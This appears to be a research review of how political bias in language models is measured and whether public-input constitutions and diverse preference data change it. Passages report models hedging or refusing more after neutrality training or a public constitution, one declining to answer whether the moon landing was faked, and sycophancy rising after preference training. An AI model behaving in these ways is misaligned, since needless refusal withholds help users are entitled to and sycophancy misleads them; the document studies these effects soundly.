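OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes bias as five behaviours: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side where several are legitimate, and refusing without a good reason. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, from five political angles ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 graded each response from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at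 worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI's own reference answers also scored above zero.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure includes responses about recipes and code. If 1% of responses concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative questions did. A remaining left lean could explain this difference, but the liberal questions may just have been more provocative.

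Neither company says in these posts which side its models take when they have to choose. Both define neutrality by how a model responds, which is reasonable for a product because responses are what users see. But a model can score well on either test and still have a lean it does not show.

Other developers have since adopted Anthropic's public test. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) combines it with 556 further sets of matched prompts, scored by two judge models that were not told which model had written each response. In English, Palmyra showed no statistically robust difference in quality between the two sides of a pair. But its behaviour on political subjects varied by language, so a good result in English may not hold in other languages.

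### Balance at the cost of helpfulness

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, separately measure rhetoric and helpfulness, which a single neutrality score can confuse. They wrote prompts about 50 pairs of topics from opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each topic. Sentiment Consistency measures whether a model uses the same rhetoric for both topics in a pair. Helpfulness Consistency measures whether its responses are direct and substantive.

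A model that hedges on everything scores well on sentiment but badly on helpfulness. Enthusiastically supporting whatever the user proposes has the opposite effect. To score high on both, a model has to argue each side properly and in the same manner.

In one example, GPT-5.5 responded to a request to criticize Christianity with a long critique under ten headings. When the request was about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered narrower criticisms of particular laws and movements, with a reminder that Muslims are diverse. Either reply might look acceptable alone, so OpenAI's method, which scores responses one at a time, could easily miss the difference. But comparing replies requires someone to decide which topics are counterparts, and treating Islam as the left's equivalent of Christianity is itself a debatable political judgment.

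When Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's public prompt pairs, GPT-5.5 scored 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%. On Sentiment Consistency, the two models scored only 38% and 40.5%, respectively. Models can therefore help both sides about equally and still write about them in different tones.

Phan and colleagues also gave Claude models the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes. Sentiment Consistency rose and Helpfulness Consistency fell by about the same amount, so at least part of the added balance came from caution. Anthropic reports more frequent acknowledgment of opposing views as a good sign, but Phan and colleagues' judge marks down responses loaded with hedges and caveats. A user who wants a persuasive essay would probably prefer Phan and colleagues' standard, while one who wants to understand an issue would prefer Anthropic's.

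### The case that the lean is only hidden

Tam argues that post-training teaches a model not to express partisanship but leaves the underlying structure in place. In the earlier comparison of two Llama 3.1 8B versions, the spread of scores across 84 prompts along Tam's partisan direction fell from 0.235 to 0.07, but the direction still separated Republican from Democratic text.

To see what had changed, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally responds to one kind of content. This one learned 32,768 features from tweets by members of Congress. Tam identified five that responded to recognizable political themes, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy of progressive laws. These five were active on some of the 84 prompts in the base model but on none in the Instruct model.

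Tam then strengthened individual features while the models were writing. With the anti-Biden feature strengthened, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the Instruct model kept describing what the programs were designed to do. Tam concludes that post-training cut the connection between the partisan structure and the text. But researchers have made the post-trained model produce partisan text again, so post-training probably weakened the connection rather than cutting it.

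The analysis also explains why the Instruct model's scores fell on the Republican side even though its text was balanced. About two thirds of the average score was a constant that came from the tweets used to build the autoencoder. Most of the rest came from a single feature that responds to numbered lists and formal language, which Republicans happened to use more in those tweets.

This careful study tested one small model, and Tam warns that the result may not hold for others. The partisan direction also came from the Instruct model, so the base model's scores have no clear political meaning.

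The five features are also weak evidence for claims about policy content in general. Tam chose them by reading the 30 tweets that activated each one most. The feature labelled social-justice advocacy was also active on prompts about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car. The 84 prompts activated 706 different features in the base model and only 244 in the Instruct model, so much more than politics changed, and the five inactive features could be part of that wider change. The Instruct model must still have represented policy content somewhere, because it listed arguments for and against abortion access.

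### Why a fair model needs to represent partisanship

The main reply to Tam is that a model needs some representation of partisanship to treat both sides fairly. Writing the strongest case for and against a wealth tax requires information about what each side believes and how each side talks, as does recognizing a loaded term and replacing it with a neutral one. If training left a model unable to distinguish Democratic from Republican language, the model would be less able to do what Anthropic asks of Claude.

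If a model still represents partisanship internally after even-handedness training, that does not prove it still has a partisan preference, because a model can be familiar with how a party talks without supporting it. The same caveat applies to perplexity.

Tam's own examples support this reply. The base model defended abortion access but attacked Medicare for All, which is little evidence that it consistently favored one party before post-training.

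However, the reply shows only that Tam's findings are compatible with a model that has no lean, not that post-training produced such a model. Evidence of a preference has to come from what a model does, especially when it has little room to hedge.

### Thirty words

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models political questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. It told them to answer in no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, which left them little room to elaborate. Schaul reports that a journalist marked each answer as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Post repeated every question five times, and the proportion of answers in each category stayed fairly stable.

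The first three columns below come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The last column is $q$ from the earlier formula, calculated from those columns.

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both | Left share of one-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% | 96% |
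| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | 91% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% | 100% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% | 100% |

Grok and Gemini have the same net lean, 7 points to the left. Grok took a side on almost three quarters of the questions, going left a little more often than right. Gemini took a side on only two of the thirty questions. Both answers leaned left, but two are too few to show what it would do if it had to choose.

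GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored almost the same on Anthropic's pairs of opposing requests, but one gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to plain questions, and the other in 7%. How evenly a model treats opposing requests evidently does little to predict whether it takes a side when a user simply asks a question.

The most obvious objection to the test is its 30-word limit, which few users would impose and which leaves little space for two arguments. The prompt also called the answer an "essay", which may have encouraged the models to argue for one side. Anthropic told the Post that Claude generally has more space for context in political discussions. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini.

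The length limit can explain why many answers were one-sided, but not why nearly all of them favored the same side. A model with no lean that had to omit something should omit left-wing arguments about as often as right-wing ones. GPT-5.5 gave only the left's arguments 24 times and only the right's once. Gemini usually included both under the same limit. Short answers are also not that unusual, since voice assistants and search summaries need them.

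The choice of questions better explains part of the lean. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, and rejecting it is hardly a distinctively left-wing position. The Decoder adds that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights. But the choice of questions doesn't explain the whole lean either. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which, according to Gallup, most Americans have supported for decades.

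The Post also used its own system prompt instead of the ones companies use in their products. If a company relies partly on its system prompt to keep a model neutral, the test would remove that effect. The results would then reflect training more closely but be less representative of what people see in the company's app.

### The same companies' models in Swedish

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test that gave models more freedom in what they wrote. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, they combined 107 proposals from Swedish politics with 77 writing tasks, such as policy briefs, speeches and social media posts. They worded each request in three ways, neutrally, in favor of the proposal, and against it. Six models wrote about 148,000 texts in Swedish, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each one on a scale from "only pro" to "only con".

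With neutral wording, OpenAI's chat model wrote mostly neutral or balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, more than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 43, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 31, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 11 and Grok 4.3 on 9. OpenAI's models therefore looked the most one-sided in the Post's test and the most neutral in this one. The tests also differ in language, country and possibly the exact version of the model, so length may not be the only reason for the different results. Still, one would expect these results from a model that leans left but has learned to present both sides when it has space.

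Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents Grok as the exception. For example, Grok was more supportive than the other chatbots of requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, and it opposed a third legal gender, which the others tended to support.

However, some of this apparent moderation comes from models going along with the request. One of the "neutral" prompts asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already assumes a side. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals in this condition. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. These proposals point in opposite political directions, so a model that supports both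 is probably following the prompt's wording. Phan and colleagues would count this as uncritical agreement, not balance.

The comparison with political parties has a similar weakness. Bruinsma and colleagues coded each party's position on a proposal as −2, −1, +1 or +2, and averaged the distance between the model's position and the party's:

$$D=\frac{1}{97}\sum_{i=1}^{97}|b_i-p_i|$$

Here $b_i$ is the model's position on proposal $i$ and $p_i$ is the party's, for the 97 proposals on which every party had a position. If a model hedges on everything, every $b_i$ is zero and $D$ is the average strength of the party's own positions. A party with strong positions on half of the proposals is at a distance of 1.5, whether it is on the left or the right, so the model looks closest to the party that takes the fewest strong positions.

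All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but no difference between parties was statistically significant. The result does not prove that the models have centrist views. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a score near zero can come from neutral texts or from texts that cancel each other out. They have also not yet finished checking the automatic classification against human coders.

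### What users perceive

Users can also judge neutrality directly. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, the political scientists whose questions the Post later used, showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 ratings. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, and many Democrats agreed. Hall's business school, Stanford GSB, reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that users rated Google's Gemini as the most neutral and OpenAI's models as the most slanted. The two companies placed the same way in the Post's test a year later.

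The ratings are good evidence that users notice a slant but weaker evidence about its source, since someone who rejects a scientific finding may see an accurate report of it as slanted.

The researchers also prompted models to take a neutral stance. The answers became more ambivalent, users saw less slant, and Republicans reported modestly more interest in using the models. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so any lean from training was still there. A drop in perceived slant therefore doesn't prove that a developer has removed a lean, because one sentence in a prompt can produce the same drop.

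Developers also have an incentive to hide leans. Hall told the Post that people preferred neutral answers even to answers matching their own party's views. A company that trains on user ratings could therefore teach its model to hedge, even if no one intended it to.

### Tests that could tell removal from hiding

Researchers would need copies of a model from just before and just after its neutrality training. They should ask both copies the same political questions in three formats: with unlimited space, with a short word limit, and as a forced choice in which each statement also appears in its opposite form. They should group questions with settled factual answers separately, because neutrality doesn't require a model to split its answers on those.

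Researchers should report $h$ and $q$ separately for each of the three formats. If training removed the lean, $q$ should move towards one half in all of them. If training only hid it, $h$ should rise when the model has space to answer at length, while $q$ in the forced choice should stay the same. Paired requests, with tone and helpfulness scored separately, would show whether the model treats both sides equally or is just cautious with everyone.

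Researchers should also include tasks that don't ask for an opinion, because neutrality training may not cover them. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models label the politics of news articles. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones, and they often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. This clear asymmetry doesn't obviously indicate a left-wing lean, because we would expect a left-leaning reader to see neutral articles as leaning right.

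*Polistemics* (2026) tests how models pass on information about political parties. Under normal conditions, scores for German parties were between 94% and 99%. When information was missing or unclear, the gaps between parties grew, and in one condition a Qwen model scored 28 points lower for Die Linke, a left-wing party, than for the other parties. Unequal treatment under difficult conditions therefore does not always mean that a left lean has come back.

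A further test is to retrain one copy of the model on left-wing material and another on an equal amount of right-wing material. If the neutral model has kept a hidden preference, it should move more easily in that direction. The earlier preferences of Liu and colleagues' partisan models returned easily after retraining, which gives some reason to expect this.

Phan and colleagues have come closest to such a before-and-after comparison. They trained Qwen3 14B with GRPO on about 1,000 prompts, half of them for balanced rhetoric and half for helpfulness. For the rhetoric prompts, a judge compared each response with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic and gave the highest balance score to responses midway between them. The reward multiplied that score by a score for helpfulness:

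$$r=r_{\text{balance}}\times r_{\text{help}}$$

Because the scores are multiplied, the model can't earn a high reward by hedging or refusing. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a perfectly balanced refusal would earn nothing, whereas adding the scores would give it half the maximum. The standard for balance still depends on the two examples, which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, and the model will inherit any slant in them.

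Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. On Anthropic's pairs, the model's score rose from 82% to 98%. The training thus made the model treat the two sides more equally without making it more evasive.

The researchers also made the model choose between outcomes, so it could not respond with balanced prose. In one test, they used its choices to infer how much it valued the lives of different groups, including people with different political orientations. These valuations became more equal after the training, even though the training had not covered them. This suggests that the training changed more than the model's tone.

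The most relevant test had the model choose between American policy proposals. According to the paper's text, the model's preferences became more centrist, but according to the chart's caption, they stayed in the same range as before. If the caption is more accurate, the training greatly changed how the model writes about politics but hardly changed which policies it chooses.

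## Public-input constitutions and more diverse preference data

A developer that trains a model to be neutral still decides what counts as neutral. Several projects have asked members of the public to supply the values instead. If a model leans left because a small group of developers and raters chose what to reward, then having a broader group choose should move the model's measured views towards the public's. Only one of the main projects has trained a model on publicly chosen values and then tested it on political questions, and the researchers found no measurable change in its lean.

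*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes that project, in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, had the public write a constitution for a model. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) present datasets of people's preferences between models' responses. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey that the company used to revise its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

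| Project | People | What they supplied | How researchers combined it | Model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Rules, and votes on rules | Agreement within each opinion group | Yes |
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Ratings in 8,011 conversations | They didn't: each rating stays linked to a person | Only in a 2026 follow-up |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries | 233,319 comparisons | They didn't: each choice stays linked to a person | Not in the study |
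| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rankings of four responses | A search for preferences shared across the crowd | No, only the document changed |

### A constitution written by the public

Participants in the Anthropic project used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the invitation as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The researchers started with 21 statements, seven of them based on the constitution Anthropic used for Claude, and participants contributed 1,127 more. After the researchers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, 275 remained.

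Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups according to how they voted, one of them nearly twice the size of the other. Huang and colleagues then ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the share of each group $g$ that agrees:

$$\mathrm{GAC}=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g)$$

Suppose the larger group has 65% of the voters. If 95% of that group and 70% of the smaller group agree with a statement, its overall support is 86% and its score is 0.67. If 86% of each group agree with a second statement, its overall support is the same but its score is 0.74. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution. That put the cutoff at 0.723, so only the second statement would be included.

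The researchers merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction for choosing between responses. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". According to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), the resulting constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's. About half of the concepts appeared in both. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

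Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. They used the same pretraining text, human helpfulness ratings, prompts and random seeds for both, which makes the comparison unusually clean.

On OpinionQA, the public constitution did not measurably change which political groups the model resembled more. But it made the model's answers 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every group, from very conservative to very liberal, which Huang and colleagues attribute to more frequent refusals to give an opinion. As with some neutrality training, the model apparently declined to take a side more often, and there is no sign that it chose a different side when it did give an opinion.

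This result is unsurprising given the selection rule. The cutoff of 0.723 meant that every principle needed agreement from at least 72% of each opinion group, which a position on abortion or taxation would rarely get. The two groups could agree that an AI should be unbiased, so the constitution included that principle.

The public model improved most clearly on BBQ, a test that asks questions about people without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large drop for disability. But a model that declines to guess does well on such questions, so greater caution could explain part of this result too.

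The two models performed about equally on tests of knowledge and school mathematics (72.3% against 72.4%, and 85.6% against 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, they preferred the standard model by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. (The results table calls this score "harmfulness", which would reverse the finding, but the text treats a higher score as better.)

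The public model was less willing than the standard model to offer opinions but more willing to state facts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. This is arguably what a public that asks for objectivity wants.

### Ratings from around the world

PRISM collected judgments about actual model responses. Participants talked to 21 models about anything they liked, about their values, and about controversial subjects. They rated up to four opening responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes a response good. Kirk and colleagues recruited 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States to match each country's census on age, ethnicity and gender. They set up 33 country studies for the rest of the world.

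They tested how the choice of raters affects other people, though they did not train a model. They repeatedly drew a sample of participants, had them choose their favorite of the 21 models, and measured how much everyone else liked that model. Small samples were more likely to choose a model that others disliked. When 100 white Americans chose, American participants as a whole were at least as satisfied as when a representative 100 chose, but non-white American participants were less satisfied.

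No model satisfied a majority. The best one for Americans was the favorite 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. Chance would give 25%, so this still indicates a fair amount of agreement.

PRISM also suggests that what people say they want from a model differs from what they rate highly. The attributes that participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response. They gave lower ratings to refusals and, to a lesser degree, to responses with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." The public constitution apparently led to more answers of this kind. The two samples differ, and style features explained only 6% of the variation in ratings. Even so, whether a developer asks people for rules or for ratings could matter as much as which people it asks.

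Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the ratings to train models and invited 530 of the original participants to judge them. All the models in the table were based on the post-trained Llama 3.1, mostly the 8B version. Participants did not know which model was which.

| Model | Chosen after the first response | Rating compared with the unmodified model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
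| Unmodified Llama | 22.0% | – |
| DPO on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| DPO adapted to each user | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on everyone's ratings produced most of the gain, and adapting the model to each person added little. It is unclear whether the diversity of the raters caused the gain, because the experiment did not include a model trained on equally many ratings from a narrow group. Any extra preference training might have helped. The fine-tuned models also wrote longer responses, and each extra 100 characters raised the odds of being chosen by 57%. The advantage of the model trained on everyone's ratings shrank sharply once the researchers adjusted for length.

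Here too, training on public input made the models slightly less inclined to commit to a clear position, with a drop of 0.11 on a 10-point scale scored by GPT-5.4. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is asking, rose by 0.50 on the same scale. Both changes matter for political answers, though nobody gave the models a political questionnaire.

### When all the responses are alike

A model can learn from ratings only about differences between the responses that people see. Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests such as travel advice, participants chose between responses written to express different values. The responses varied along two scales, one from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual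 autonomy ("self-expression"). People's choices centered on the balanced responses and spread widely in all five countries. In English, the responses of 21 leading models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side, where only 41% of people's scores fell.

Some of the spread in participants' scores must be due to chance. If the two scales had the same number of prompts, each participant saw about seven prompts per scale. A participant who picked at random among the three written responses would then typically score about 0.15 away from the middle of the 0-to-1 scale. But chance can't explain why nearly all the models score on the same side of the middle.

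When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses from a model independently, the usual method, at least one expressed traditional values on only 15% of prompts. A religious rater could therefore show a preference for such a response only on those prompts. Asking a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. For survival values, it rose from 30% to 53%. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because each response makes another of the same kind less likely.

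They tested the effect on training with PRISM's prompts. GPT-4o picked the response closest to a target value, such as traditional values, and they trained Llama models on its choices. With ordinary responses, the fine-tuned models expressed the target value more than the original model did in about half of the comparisons, as expected by chance. Using responses from 21 different models did not change this. With deliberately varied responses, the share rose to about 70% to 90%. The result fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference training changes views little when both responses in a pair take the same stance.

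This is the best evidence here that a change in preference data can change the values a model expresses. The researchers changed the responses but kept the same judge, so it is not evidence about diverse raters. GPT-4o also scored the results. The team then collected the Community Alignment dataset from real people using varied responses, but they report no model trained on it, so they have not yet shown that it has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues say traditional and secular values correlate with common political divides, but these values are not the same as right and left.

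### Public input to OpenAI's rules

OpenAI also asked participants to rank four responses to each prompt, three of which it had generated to cover different opinions about the best answer. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. It agreed with participants about 80% of the time, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had already learned from human preferences, so the 80% agreement may partly reflect that training rather than the Spec.

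Researchers and a second automated process turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified its rules on political content for a broad audience but declined to allow political content tailored to particular people, although participants had supported it. OpenAI's stated concerns include large-scale targeted political persuasion, which someone ranking a single response has no reason to consider.

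OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants or report how a model trained on the revised Spec behaves. The project shows that public input can change a company's rules, but not whether it changes a model's measured views.

### Training for more than one view

Sampling a more varied group of people reveals disagreement in the preference data, but developers still have to decide how to handle it. Ordinary preference optimization pools everyone's choices into one reward, which can make a model favor the majority's answer almost every time, even when the majority is small. Alternative methods aim for different kinds of pluralism.

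Group-specific reward models keep the disagreement by learning a separate reward for each group. A developer can train one model per group, which gives steerable pluralism, or combine the rewards in a single model. MaxMin-RLHF, a method that Zhang and colleagues cite, combines them by favoring the worst-off group:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r_g(x,y)]$$

Suppose 80% of people give answer A a score of 1 and the other 20% give it 0, while answer B scores 0.7 with the majority and 0.6 with the minority. A pooled reward favors A, which has the higher average (0.80 against 0.68). The rule above chooses B, because B's lowest group score is 0.6 and A's is 0. Combining the rewards this way produces a compromise, which is pluralistic in the Overton sense only if it presents both views.

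Distributional pluralism needs a different target. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* lists work by Suh and colleagues that fine-tunes models on survey data to predict how opinions are distributed. A natural way to do this is to minimize

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_{\text{people}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

which is zero only when the model gives each answer as often as people do. Matching the public in this way suits survey simulation better than advice, where chance would decide which side each user hears.

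Models can also adapt to the individual user, which is steerable pluralism for one person at a time. The personalized model in *PRISM-X* learned a short numerical code for each user from that person's ratings and placed it before every prompt. Its training loss was a weighted average:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{generic}}$$

The first term is the DPO loss with the user's own code, and the second is the loss with a generic code, which the model uses for new users. A simpler option is to put users' stated values in the prompt. PRISM participants had written short instructions for an ideal AI, and 92% of those who returned two years later said theirs still fit. Yet responses personalized by describing the user in the prompt were less popular than unpersonalized ones, largely because they were shorter.

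Participants were more comfortable with a model that learns from preferences they state or responses they rate than with one that infers their preferences from demographics or chat history. On political questions, the danger is that a model steered to each user's values would look balanced across the population while giving each person answers that match what they already believe.

*CommunityBench* (2026) also describes modular designs, which keep perspectives in separate components instead of merging them into one policy. These designs could support steerable pluralism by using one component at a time, or Overton pluralism by presenting several perspectives together.

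### Does the sample represent the people affected?

Each sample leaves out people whom the models affect. Anthropic's excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, and the researchers could not balance it by race. It was also entirely American, although people elsewhere use Claude. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and PRISM's had to speak it. For *PLURAL* (2026), a global dataset of values, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared models, but the researchers could not repeat this in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because the recruitment platform had too few participants there.

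Simulated people are a poor substitute for real participants. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the same four conversations that the participant had ranked. GPT-4o picked the participant's favorite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings identified the conversation they ranked first 69% of the time.

### What happens to minorities

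*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective constitution is a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus partly addresses this, because one group can block a principle that the other supports. But it protects only groups that can be identified from the voting data. If 5% of participants, spread evenly over both groups, reject a principle that everyone else accepts, agreement is 95% in each group, the score is 0.90, and the principle passes easily. Religious or ethnic minorities could well be in this position if their votes differ from the majority's on only a few statements.

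The rule for combining people's preferences may matter more than the sample, as it did for toxicity in Ali and colleagues' experiment. PRISM and Community Alignment keep each person's choices separate, so other researchers can at least compare rules.

### Do written principles control behaviour?

When *C3AI* (2025) reviewed the field, nobody had directly tested whether models follow the constitutions they are trained on. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of this for their own models. In their examples, the model trained on the public constitution tended to agree with its principles when asked about them. This suggests that it may follow them, but a model can endorse a principle without following it.

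Earlier work summarized in *C3AI* found that specific principles steer fine-grained behaviour better than general ones. This is a difficulty for public constitutions, because people agree most readily on general principles. One such principle calls for the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". It doesn't specify whether the model should answer a question about gun control with both sides' arguments or refuse to answer, and only the first would achieve Overton pluralism. The model also had to resolve conflicts between principles without guidance.

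### Does the public replace what causes the lean?

Huang and colleagues changed only the constitution. If Anthropic's constitution were the main source of the political lean, replacing it should have reduced the lean, but it didn't measurably do so. This is some evidence that the lean comes mainly from something else, though half of the concepts stayed the same and the extra refusals may have hidden a small shift.

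Public ratings have a similar limit, because they come after pretraining and usually after a developer's own post-training. In the encyclopedia experiment from *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Qwen3-8B was already more receptive to left-wing users before any extra training, and training on Grokipedia's text was enough to make it more receptive to right-wing users instead. If much of the lean comes from training text, letting the public only choose principles or rate responses may give it influence over the wrong part of training.

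### When the public is wrong

Even a perfectly representative process can produce bad principles, because a majority can believe something false or want a model to demean an unpopular group. Group-aware consensus filters out principles that divide people but does not remove errors they share. Ratings have the same weakness. *PRISM-X* found that people gave higher ratings to more sycophantic responses, even after adjustment for length, and warns that such traits may harm users in the long run. The original PRISM study also raises the question of whether "legitimate" feedback has limits, for example when one person wants a model to argue for one side and others want it to stay neutral.

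Defenders of public input can reply that democracies limit majorities too, with rights that a vote cannot remove. A developer could fix some constraints in advance, such as accuracy on settled facts and a ban on demeaning people, and let the public decide the rest, including how readily a model gives opinions. *Collective Constitutional AI* draws on an argument by the philosopher Iason Gabriel that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair process. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public set the objectives and experts work out the rules that serve them.

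Constraints on public input answer the worry about illiberal majorities but give power to whoever sets them. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises public-input projects for collecting participants' input without giving them any power over the final model. The timing of the constraints also matters. Anthropic's researchers set their criteria for removing statements before the vote, although applying them still took judgment. OpenAI's reviewers decided what to allow after seeing what people wanted. Their reasons may have been good, but participants could not have known beforehand which of their preferences the company would accept.
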